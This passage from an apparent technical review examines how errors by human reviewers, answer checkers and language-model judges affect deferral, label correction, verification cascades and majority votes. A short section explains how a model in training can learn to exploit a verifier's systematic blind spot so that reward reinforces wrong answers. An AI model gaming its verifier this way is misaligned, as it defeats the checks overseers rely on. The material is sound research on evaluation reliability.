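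The agreement is encouraging, but each person gave only 200 answers, too few to confirm the smallest gain. The agreement is also in the accuracy of the whole system, which does not measure how often people erred on the images the system deferred. Labellers of everyday photographs probably meet fewer very hard cases than curators of medical terms.

### Reviewers with too much to do

So far *e* and *c* have been constants, but both can rise with the number of candidates in the queue. Saketos and colleagues let the cost rise by adding a waiting cost for each round a case spends in the queue. If the expert has a fixed chance of finishing one case in each round, the tenth case in line has, on average, ten times the waiting cost of the first. The best policy therefore sends fewer cases for review as the queue grows and accepts more of the model's answers without review.

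Reviewers may also check less carefully when they are busy. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews drafts written by AI. Every hour spent on one draft delays all the others, so the team skips drafts whose risk of error is below a threshold and spends less time on the rest. In one worked case, making risky drafts more common while keeping the number of drafts the same raised the threshold from 0.106 to 0.329.

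In the model, the team stops checking a draft when its remaining risk falls to the threshold, so every draft it reviews still has a 10.6% chance of containing an error in the first case and a 33% chance in the second. For a draft that starts with a 50% risk, review time falls from 46 minutes to 13. These figures come from chosen parameters, not observed teams, but they show how the reviewer's error rate could triple without anyone being tired or careless.

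Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated tiredness directly. Their expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after *n* reviews = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the number of reviews at the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets its steepness. Only cases sent to the expert count toward *n*. With values from the middle of the ranges used for one set of images, the expert errs 12% of the time after 35 reviews, 33% after 75 and 53% after 115.

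Under these conditions, each review makes later reviews less accurate. If one more review raises the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point for the next 50, it causes 0.05 extra errors, which equals the entire penalty for a review in the first example. A sensible system therefore sends the expert only the cases where a review helps most.

Zhang and colleagues trained a system to do this and compared it with methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant. They averaged accuracy over all possible divisions of the work between classifier and expert. When every method could train on the fatigue pattern being tested, the new system was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative if the expert stayed accurate, and 5 points more accurate if the expert tired quickly. The comparison favours a method designed for this kind of fatigue. The simulation also treats every case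 as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session. Even a test based on a decline recorded among radiologists used simulated answers.

Mou and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the decline and instead let the system learn from the expert's recent results. This brings back the problem of missing verdicts, because once the system stops sending cases to a tired expert, it gets no results that would show the expert has recovered. They suggest still sending the expert an occasional case to check.

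A simpler remedy is to limit the workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes plotting reviewers' recorded errors against their daily workload and setting a cap safely below the point where errors begin to rise. Auditors would then occasionally slip known errors into the queue to check that the cap still works. With a fixed cap, though, the share of candidates reviewed shrinks as the number of candidates grows, so the automatic decisions matter more.

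### How much correction is worth buying

The same question arises when people correct a classifier's training data. Here a candidate is an existing label, which the reviewer either keeps or replaces. In *A Simulation-Based Approach for Quantifying the Impact of Interactive Label Correction*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) falsified 5% to 65% of the training labels in collections of clothing pictures and news articles, and had a simulated annotator correct some of them. Across about 181,000 trials, they retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy on clean test data.

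Correcting wrong labels improved the classifier in 94% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, though each further tenth corrected generally brought a smaller gain. When 45% of the labels were wrong, correcting the first tenth of the wrong ones usually gave the most improvement for the effort, but when 65% were wrong, a tenth was too little. When fewer than about 20% were wrong, correction helped little, and in some trials it made the classifier slightly worse. The results were similar for real labelling errors in a collection of photographs.

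The annotator in these trials made no mistakes and looked only at wrong labels, so the reported effort leaves out the work of finding them. Wang and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound and leave imperfect correction to future work. A reviewer's mistakes matter most when most labels are already right. The cleanest version of the photograph labels was 9% wrong. By the break-even condition, a reviewer with a 10% error rate who checked all of them would increase the number of wrong labels from 90 to 100 in every 1,000.

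## Random and systematic errors at the same average rate

The calculations so far required only the number of mistakes of each kind that a reviewer makes. A simulation must also specify which verdicts are wrong. This matters whenever the pipeline gets a second verdict on the same item, uses only some of the items, or lets the generator adapt to the verdicts.

### Five ways to program a mistake

The simplest simulated oracle errs independently on each query. The program finds the reference answer, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and reverses the answer if the number is below *e*. It keeps no record, so a second query about the same candidate gets a new draw. This represents slips, as well as the chance variation in a language model's answers when it gets the same question twice.

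The second model, the fixed-answer oracle of the ontology-matching contests, adds a memory to the first. The program draws a verdict once for each candidate, stores it and reuses it. This represents a reviewer who doesn't change their mind about a candidate.

In the third model, the error rate rises with difficulty. Each candidate *i* gets its own rate *e*ᵢ, for instance 5% for the easiest three quarters and 65% for the rest, which averages 20%. The experimenter has to decide what counts as difficult. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, used classifiers for this. They trained a varied set of classifiers on about half of an image collection, using the correct labels, and then used them to label the other half, so the mistakes depended on the images themselves.

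To compare their classifiers' errors with people's, Gu and colleagues used CIFAR10-H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. Most photographs had few wrong labels and a small number had many, and the classifiers' labels followed the same pattern. Coin tosses at the classifiers' average error rate of 10.8% did not reproduce it. With 50 tosses per photograph, only about 0.3% of photographs would have no wrong label, and practically none would have a wrong majority. The resemblance is only in the overall pattern, since Gu and colleagues did not expect their classifiers to err on the same photographs as people.

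The fourth model is a one-sided bias. Instead of a single *e*, the program uses the two rates *t* and *f*, and checks whether the candidate is correct before it draws. Both rates are low for a strict oracle, such as a test suite that demands one exact output format, and high for a lenient one, such as a reviewer who tends to approve anything that looks plausible. Of the five models, only this one necessarily changes the result of a single pass, because strict and lenient oracles with the same error rate differ in precision and recall.

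The fifth model covers errors that the oracle shares with the generator. One way to program it is to store the oracle's answer to each question, make some of those answers wrong, and accept any candidate that matches the stored answer. The experimenter chooses how often the oracle's wrong answers match the generator's. If they always match, the oracle accepts every mistake the generator makes. This represents a model that checks its own work, or a programmer who misreads a specification and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading.

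An experimenter can combine these models. A strict oracle can have a memory, for example, and its strictness can increase with difficulty.

### Two reviewers who are wrong 20% of the time

Suppose reviewer A has a 20% chance of erring each time it reviews a candidate. Reviewer B always errs on a fixed set containing 20% of the correct candidates and 20% of the wrong ones, and never errs on the others.

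Reviewers A and B each judge the same 1,000 candidates once, and 800 of the candidates are correct. B rejects 160 correct candidates and accepts 40 wrong ones, so 640 of the 680 it accepts are correct. A's counts depend on chance, but their averages match B's. Each reviewer gives 800 right verdicts on average, with precision of about 94%, so the expected accuracy of one pass can't distinguish them.

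The definition does not specify whether the candidates in B's fixed set have anything in common. If the experimenter picked them at random, B is a fixed-answer oracle. If they share a feature, such as names made up of abbreviations, B's error is systematic.

Repetition separates the two reviewers most directly, because a second look gives A another chance to be right and gives B none.

A's errors are also spread evenly, at about 20% in any part of the pile, while B may get everything wrong in one part and nothing wrong elsewhere. A researcher who works only with the entries under one heading of an ontology could find all of B's mistakes there. But once somebody notices the pattern, the pipeline can send that kind of candidate to a different reviewer, which isn't possible with A's scattered mistakes.

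A third difference is how far accuracy varies from batch to batch. If the candidates in a batch are unrelated, A and B vary equally. But candidates often come in groups, such as several answers to the same problem. Let *ρ* be the correlation between a reviewer's errors on two candidates from the same group. For a batch of *n* candidates in groups of *m*, the variance of the error rate is

*e*(1 − *e*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

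Statisticians call the bracketed expression the *design effect*. Dividing *n* by it gives the number of independent verdicts that would estimate the error rate with the same precision.

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates (eight answers to each of 125 problems), assuming that B misjudges either all the answers to a problem or none. The reviewer in the middle row follows the difficulty model, with an error rate of 5% on three quarters of the problems and 65% on the rest.

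| Reviewer | Correlation *ρ* | Chance of misjudging all eight answers to a problem | Standard deviation of the batch's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 in 390,000 | 1.3 points |
| 5% or 65%, by difficulty | 0.42 | 1 in 126 | 2.5 points |
| B | 1 | 1 in 5 | 3.6 points |

The middle reviewer's errors are drawn at random again on each review, as A's are, but its error rate depends on the problem. That variation in rate alone produces a correlation of 0.42, so correlated errors are not enough to show that a reviewer has a fixed blind spot.

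The last difference is whether a search can find the weakness. A generator that keeps trying will eventually get a wrong candidate past A, but this doesn't help it choose what to try next, because every other wrong candidate still has a one-in-five chance of passing. If B's mistakes share a feature, one success can reveal a whole class of wrong candidates that always pass. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a systematic false accept *exploitable* when a model in training can produce its trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce that behavior. A blind spot that the generator never reaches is therefore not exploitable. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues planted different kinds of errors in a verifier used for training and concluded that its overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly.

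### Answer checkers that reject correct answers

Programs that check mathematical answers against an answer key come close to the strict model. They tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four collections and had language models answer each one twice. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled the 8,000 answers as correct or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

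Huang and colleagues then ran three widely used checkers on the answers from a strong reasoning model. Precision was above 99%, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% in the hardest collection. They also missed more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Gupta and Joshi put the average true-accept rate of such checkers on mathematics at 86% to 93%, but they rely on the same experiment, so their range does not independently confirm the result. They report rates of 35% to 58% on general science questions.

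A symmetric simulation would misrepresent these checkers. If half the candidates are correct, a precision of 99% and a true-accept rate of 86% imply that the checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts about 0.9% of wrong ones, for an overall error rate of 7.4%. A symmetric oracle with *e* = 7.4% would make about eight times as many false accepts as the checker and about half as many false rejects.

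The few false accepts can also have a specific cause. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would allow. It could have excellent precision on ordinary homework problems but be unreliable on counting problems with large answers.

The error rate also depends on a problem's difficulty, at least for language models that judge answers without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which such a verifier rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

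*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how errors cluster within a problem. A small language model answered each of 24,998 mathematical problems eight times, and the checkers' errors within these sets of eight had a correlation of 0.53. By the design-effect formula, the eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. In the example with 1,000 candidates and a 20% error rate, this correlation would give a standard deviation of 2.7 points, about twice reviewer A's.

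The clustering depended on the form of the answer. Xin found almost none for answers with units or percent signs, but correlations of 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This would fit a checker that mishandles certain notations, since eight answers to one problem usually share a notation. But Xin warns that the pooled figure may also reflect some problems being harder than others, as with the reviewer in the middle row of the table. The spread of a batch's accuracy is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy is not, because better handling of fractions will not help if the errors cluster on hard problems. The size of the correlation is also less certain than one might expect from such a large sample, because people labelled only 5,556 of the nearly 200,000 answers, and most of the estimate therefore does not rest on human judgment of what counted as an error.

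### Verifiers that reject everything

Errors are even more concentrated when AI agents write the verifier. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as fixing a software bug or handling a bank customer's request. The models had to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases.

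Every model's verifiers rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. On average, they rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Most false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In the records of nine models, such verifiers produced 88% to 96% of all false rejects.

Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a separate batch of verifiers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main comparison. Depending on the settings, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything and accounted for at least 93% of the false rejects. These figures imply that the other verifiers rejected only a few percent of valid solutions. A simulated oracle with the same average would reject about a third of the valid solutions to every task. An agent that submitted several valid solutions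 would soon get one past that oracle, but it would never get one past a verifier that rejects everything.

One such verifier had to identify three office items in a retail task. Its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. The agents could test their programs before submitting them, but the tests often relied on the same mistaken assumptions as the programs. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers from 12 tasks. The agents had tested eight of them only on solutions that the faulty check happened to allow, and had never got a correct solution to pass the other eight. These cases show how the errors survive testing, but not how common each cause is, because the researchers chose them to explain known failures.

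In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar leaning towards rejection. On 33 tasks that an agent carries out from the command line, their system's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmark's official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong solutions. In a test on customer-service dialogues, they removed the rules that told the agent writing the checks to judge outcomes and keep the checks loose. The agent then wrote more checks and rejected more correct candidates, as one would expect, since each extra condition is another way for a valid solution to fail. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not wholly independent.

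### Models that accept their own mistakes

Language models that judge answers directly often accept wrong answers more readily than they reject correct ones. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images from five collections, then asked each model, in a fresh session, whether its own answer was correct. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, the verdict was wrong 48.5% of the time. A coin toss would be wrong almost as often but would accept only half of the wrong answers, whereas the models accepted 71%. The false-accept rate was higher than the false-reject rate in 27 of the 30 combinations.

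In one set of pathology images, the models accepted 74% of the wrong answers and 81% of the correct ones (the 81% is calculated from the reported rates). Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only 1.09.

High acceptance could come from shared error or from models approving nearly everything. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six without showing which model had written them. They then adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easily other models accepted each generator's errors. All six models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' mistakes. A model that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of comparable mistakes of its own.

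Jin and colleagues had a model solve problems again without seeing its first answers, which were known to be wrong. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. The attempts were separate but used the same model and image. This is close to the fifth error model, where the oracle accepts whatever matches its own stored answer. The numbers may not carry over to larger models or other subjects. Jin and colleagues found false acceptance 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

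Vocabulary matching provides a smaller example of a shared error. In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, Rovai (2026) asked two language models to match terms between standards for defence and engineering data. One standard uses "event" for something that lasts for a while and has participants. Another uses "event" for an instantaneous boundary in time, so the correct match is its term "activity". Both models matched "event" with "event".

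The models scored 6 and 7 out of 12, matching the easy terms correctly but failing where the standards diverged. Rovai says that 12 queries support no quantitative claim. One model was also a specialised version of the other, so their agreement is weak evidence. The test asked them to choose a match from a list instead of accepting or rejecting a proposed pair. But LogMap, the matching software in the anatomy task, accepted the same false match. If LogMap had passed this pair on for review, a language model misled by the same word would not have rejected it.

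## Repeated and layered checks of the same candidate

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each check the same 1,000 candidates three times, and 800 of the candidates are correct. Both reviewers misjudge 20% of candidates in each check, but A makes new errors each time while B repeats the same ones.

If the majority of the three verdicts decides, A gets a candidate wrong only if it errs at least twice. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single check. B gives the same verdict all three times, so its error rate stays at 20%.

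The system could instead require three acceptances. A would then accept a wrong candidate only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but it would also accept a correct one only 51.2% of the time (0.8³), so its false reject rate would rise from 20% to 48.8%. If one acceptance out of three is enough, A's false accept rate is 48.8% and its false reject rate is 0.8%. B's error rates are 20% under every rule.

| Reviewer and rule | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Right decisions |
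|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one look | 640 | 40 | 94.1% | 800 |
| A, majority of three | 717 | 21 | 97.2% | 896 |
| A, all three must accept | 410 | 2 | 99.6% | 608 |
| A, any one may accept | 794 | 98 | 89.0% | 896 |
| B, any of these rules | 640 | 40 | 94.1% | 800 |

Requiring three acceptances leaves the smallest share of wrong candidates in the output but also produces the fewest correct decisions. Compared with a single check, it rejects 38 more wrong candidates and 230 more correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false accept does at least six times as much harm as a false reject.

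The rules also require different numbers of verdicts, because the system can stop as soon as the outcome is settled. On average, A gives 2,200 verdicts if all three must accept, 2,320 if a majority must accept, and 1,480 if one acceptance is enough.

### All must accept, or any may accept

In a *cascade*, a candidate survives only if every check accepts it. If the checks err independently, each acceptance multiplies the odds by the same factor:

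odds after *k* acceptances = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*t*/*f*)^*k*

If a candidate must pass *k* independent checks, recall falls to *t*^*k*, where *t* is the share of correct candidates that each check accepts and *f* is the share of incorrect ones. When 200 of 1,000 candidates are correct, 95% precision requires a *t*/*f* of 76. An oracle with a 10% error rate has a *t*/*f* of only 9, but two independent checks by it multiply the odds that an accepted candidate is correct by 81, which is enough to reach that precision, and keep 81% of the correct candidates.

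For other rules, let *x* be the chance that one reviewer accepts a candidate (*t* if it is correct, *f* if it is wrong). The chance that at least *k* of *n* independent reviewers accept it is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *x*^*j* (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz used this arithmetic to compare ways of organising an economy in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986). They described two ways of choosing investment projects. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher bureau, and both must approve. In a *polyarchy*, two firms decide separately, and a project that one firm rejects can go to the other. If each bureau or firm approves a project with probability *x*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *x*² and the polyarchy with probability *x*(2 − *x*).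 The polyarchy therefore accepts more of both the good projects and the bad ones.

The gap between the two probabilities is 2*x*(1 − *x*), the chance that two reviewers disagree. Choosing between the structures therefore comes down to what the system should do with split decisions. With *R* as the cost of a false reject and *A* as the cost of a false accept, the polyarchy does better if

*p* × *t*(1 − *t*) × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *f*(1 − *f*) × *A*

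Two looks by reviewer A produce split verdicts on 256 correct candidates and 64 wrong ones. If wrongly accepting a candidate is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the system should accept all of these split cases. It then makes 896 right decisions across all candidates, as many as with the majority of three looks. The third look doesn't help because correct candidates outnumber wrong ones four to one among the split cases, and even a third verdict to reject can't make a candidate more likely wrong than correct.

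Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the best voting threshold for a committee of *n* members. Their condition amounts to accepting a candidate that gets *j* acceptances if

(*t*/*f*)^*j* × ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*))^(*n* − *j*) > (1 − *p*)*A* / (*pR*)

A simple majority is best if reviewers are as likely to accept a bad candidate as to reject a good one, and accepting every candidate would break even. If reviewers are more likely to accept a bad candidate than to reject a good one, and accepting every candidate would cause a net loss, the committee should require more than a majority. When both conditions are reversed, less than a majority is enough.

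Combining the two structures can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose four independent reviewers with A's error rate work in two pairs, and a candidate passes if both members of either pair accept it. False rejects fall from 20% to 13.0% and false accepts from 20% to 7.8%. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, argued that enough layers of this kind would let even very fallible reviewers screen perfectly, provided they do better than chance, and that only the cost of so many reviews prevents it. The argument also depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes, since four copies of reviewer B would still err 20% of the time.

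These results treat *t* and *f* as fixed, although people may adjust their standards to their position in the system. In the 1985 paper on economic systems, Sah and Stiglitz also let each reviewer choose how good a project must look before approving it. Firms in a polyarchy then set a higher standard than bureaus in a hierarchy, because nobody rechecks an approval and another firm has already rejected some of the projects they see. In one worked case, this reversed the advice, and the polyarchy did better when fewer than half the projects were good. Anyone who measures a reviewer's error rates in one structure and assumes they hold in another could therefore choose the wrong structure.

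### When later checks repeat earlier mistakes

Most real checkers fall somewhere between A and B. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, modelled this middle ground by giving each wrong candidate its own chance *α* of passing a check. One wrong answer might look convincing and pass 90% of the time, while another passes 5% of the time. The checks are independent once *α* is given, and the average of *α* over all wrong candidates is the false-accept rate *f*. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong candidate is

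*ρ* = variance of *α* / (*f*(1 − *f*))

A correlation of 0 describes reviewer A and a correlation of 1 describes reviewer B.

The chance that a random wrong candidate passes *k* checks is the average of *α*^*k*. If *α* varies, this is larger than *f*^*k* for any *k* above 1, because the first check removes mostly the wrong candidates that are easy to catch and leaves a harder group for the second.

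In Han's main example, half the candidates are correct, every correct one passes, and wrong ones pass 30% of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.3. The values of *α* follow a beta distribution. The first check lets through 30% of the wrong candidates it receives, the second 51%, the third 62%, the fourth 69% and the fifth 74%. The table starts from 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong candidates.

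| Checks | Wrong ones left, independent checks | Wrong ones left, correlation 0.3 | Precision, independent checks | Precision, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | almost none | 18 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

An engineer who measured a single check and assumed independence would expect a precision of 99.8% after five checks. Because the checks are correlated, the actual precision is 95.3%, so the output contains about twenty times as many errors as expected. Four independent checks would give higher precision than ten correlated ones.

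In this example, no wrong candidate is certain to pass, so precision still creeps towards 100%. A blind spot prevents even that. If a share *w* of the wrong candidates always pass and every correct candidate passes too, precision can never exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If half the candidates are correct and every check misses the same tenth of the wrong ones, at most 91% of the accepted candidates will be correct, however many checks the system adds.

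### When more checks do harm

The discussion so far assumes that correct candidates always pass. Han also considered checkers that reject some correct candidates and whose true-accept rate also varies between candidates. For example, valid code written in an unusual style may fail repeatedly. Another check then raises precision only if the surviving correct candidates are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong ones.

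Han's example uses the same wrong candidates and lets correct ones pass 67% of the time on average. Precision is 69.0% after one check and peaks at 78.7% after five. At the sixth check, 77.7% of the surviving wrong candidates pass, compared with 76.5% of the surviving correct ones, so precision begins to fall. After 20 checks it is 62.3%, lower than after one. If the checks were independent, precision would keep rising towards 100%, because each check accepts correct candidates more than twice as often as wrong ones on average.

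When each candidate is checked many times, the average pass rates matter less than how many wrong and correct candidates pass nearly every time. Adding checks keeps helping if fewer wrong candidates than correct ones do so. If more wrong candidates do, enough checks will eventually do harm.

Low recall is a reason to stop much earlier, because only 18% of the correct candidates have survived all five checks when precision peaks. Han suggests that false rejects take up time rather than reduce precision when a system can generate a new answer to replace each rejected one. Replacement solves the recall problem, but if the new answers resemble the old ones, the same two pass rates apply and precision will still fall after the fifth check.

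### Measuring the correlation with two verdicts

To estimate *ρ*, a researcher needs a set of wrong answers and two verdicts on each. Let *m*₁ be the share of verdicts that are acceptances and *m*₂ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts both times. Then

*ρ* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

Suppose a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers, and it checks each of 1,000 wrong answers twice. If the two verdicts on each answer were independent, it would accept about 90 of the answers both times. If it instead accepts 153 both times, the correlation between the verdicts is (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3.

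The correlation should be measured on wrong answers from the generator that the checker will face in use. Han cites a test in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A correlation measured on errors from another source could therefore be much too low.

Two verdicts per candidate are enough to estimate the correlation between checks, but not to predict the precision of a long cascade. Three groups of wrong answers can share a false-accept rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 and still lead to different precision. In Han's example, precision after five checks is 95.3%. If half the wrong answers pass 5% of the time and the other half pass 55% of the time, precision is instead 97.5%. If 11% always pass and the rest pass 21% of the time, it is 89.7%, and more checks can hardly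 raise it.

Finding a blind spot takes many more verdicts. Han simulated one case in which a tenth of the wrong answers always passed and another in which that tenth passed 97% of the time. Long-run precision is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the data from the two cases were nearly identical with five verdicts per answer and clearly different with 50.

All of Han's tests used synthetic data. When the checker's verdicts followed the model's assumptions, a fit based on eight verdicts per answer predicted a precision of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. This confirms that the estimation method works if the model is right, but not that real checkers follow the model. That is particularly uncertain when a cascade mixes different kinds of checker, because the model describes each candidate by a single *α*.

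### Majority votes with shared mistakes

The classic argument for voting is the *Condorcet jury theorem* of 1785. If jurors vote independently and are right more often than not, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the jury grows. Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in two papers in the early 1990s. The second, like Han's model, lets the chance of acceptance vary from case to case. When jurors share a chance of being right that varies in this way, a very large jury decides correctly only in the cases where that chance is above one half.

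The reviewer who errs 5% of the time on three quarters of the problems and 65% of the time on the rest has an average error rate of 20%. Taking the majority of three looks reduces this to 18.5%, but the rate rises to 19.2% with five looks and 20.0% with seven. With very many looks it approaches 25%, because the majority is then nearly always wrong on the hard quarter.

For precision, what matters is whether voting helps wrong candidates more than correct ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact condition. Let *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the chances that a majority of *k* verdicts accepts a correct and a wrong candidate. Voting lowers precision, compared with one verdict, if

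*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁

Suppose 40% of candidates are correct. Among the wrong ones, 60% have a 75% chance of acceptance at each verdict, and the others have a 5% chance. A single verdict then accepts 47% of wrong candidates, and a majority vote over very many verdicts accepts 60%. If judges always accept the same 90% of correct candidates and always reject the rest, voting doesn't change how many correct candidates are accepted, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct candidate instead has a 60% chance of acceptance at each verdict, the vote accepts them all, and precision rises from 46% to 53% even though the vote accepts more wrong candidates than a single verdict does.

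Iyengar tested the condition on published verdicts from eight language models that had judged another model's answers to questions from MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The test compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, with each verdict drawn from a randomly chosen judge.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
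| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Share of questions on which voting changed precision | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
| Average precision, one verdict to nine | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Voting met the condition for harm there, but the harm was tiny. The practical loss was eight extra verdicts that improved nothing. On GPQA, consulting the same panel more than once was well worthwhile. Since the same eight judges produced both results, nobody could have known from the panel's make-up alone whether voting would be worthwhile.

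### How many votes a panel is worth

The design effect also applies to several judges of one candidate. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ*, their votes are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the right answer to each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent votes. Five of the models were worth 1.96, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

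The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two other collections, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Picking the best judge requires some reference answers, so a team without any might still prefer the panel to a judge chosen at random.

Agreement within the panel was also weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and their shared answer was right 91% of the time. Unanimous answers from nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong.

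Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error patterns and predicted a panel accuracy of about 94%, 22 percentage points above the panel's actual accuracy. Allowing for items on which the human annotators disagreed explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. But human disagreement does not reveal which items are easy for people and hard for language models in general. A model can also be marked wrong for siding with a large minority of the annotators. The figure of two votes is therefore tied to this kind of test, although it changed little across the three collections, and a separate task of choosing the better of two answers gave 2.0.

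Han recommends replacing repeated checks with different ones, such as a model from another family, another source of evidence or a tool that tests the answer directly. Kohli's results suggest that changing only the model family may help less than expected. The correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a second judge added between a quarter and nearly three quarters of an independent vote, depending on the pair.

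### Estimating reviewers' error rates without reference answers

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally. If the system knows each reviewer's *t* and *f*, it can weight the verdicts instead. It starts with the odds that a candidate is correct, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies them by *t*/*f* for each reviewer who accepts and by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*) for each who rejects. Suppose half the candidates are correct. If two reviewers with 30% error rates accept a candidate and one with a 5% error rate rejects it, the odds are (7/3)² × 1/19. The candidate wins the majority vote but has a 22% chance of being correct.

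In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reviewers' error rates without reference answers. As Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) describe it in *SURF*, the method starts with a guess at every answer, such as the majority verdict. It compares each reviewer's verdicts with these guesses to estimate that reviewer's error rates, then uses the rates to weight the verdicts and improve the guesses. It repeats these two steps until the results settle.

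It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without any right answers, but patterns of agreement contain the information. Take three independent reviewers who err 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, equally on correct and wrong candidates. The first agrees with the second on 74% of candidates and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. For any two independent reviewers *i* and *j*,

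2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*e*ᵢ)(1 − 2*e*ⱼ)

Three reviewers form three pairs, and each pair gives one equation for the three unknown error rates. If each reviewer is better than chance, solving the equations gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

This method requires reviewers to err independently, and its results can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose the second and third reviewers are copies of reviewer B, so they always agree with each other and err on the same 20% of candidates. The first reviewer still errs independently 10% of the time and agrees with each copy on 74% of candidates. The equations now give the copies an error rate of zero and the first reviewer an error rate of 26%. A system that weighted verdicts by these estimates would ignore its best reviewer and repeat every mistake the copies make.

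Lockhart and colleagues simulated a milder form of this problem. A classifier labelled 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and simulated users could correct its labels. When a user was too busy to answer, the system counted the silence as agreement, which repeated any mistake the classifier had made. With five users per image and error rates of 25% for both users and classifier, the Dawid–Skene method recovered every label when all users answered. When each user was silent 30% of the time, its accuracy fell to 92%, compared with 88% for a majority vote.

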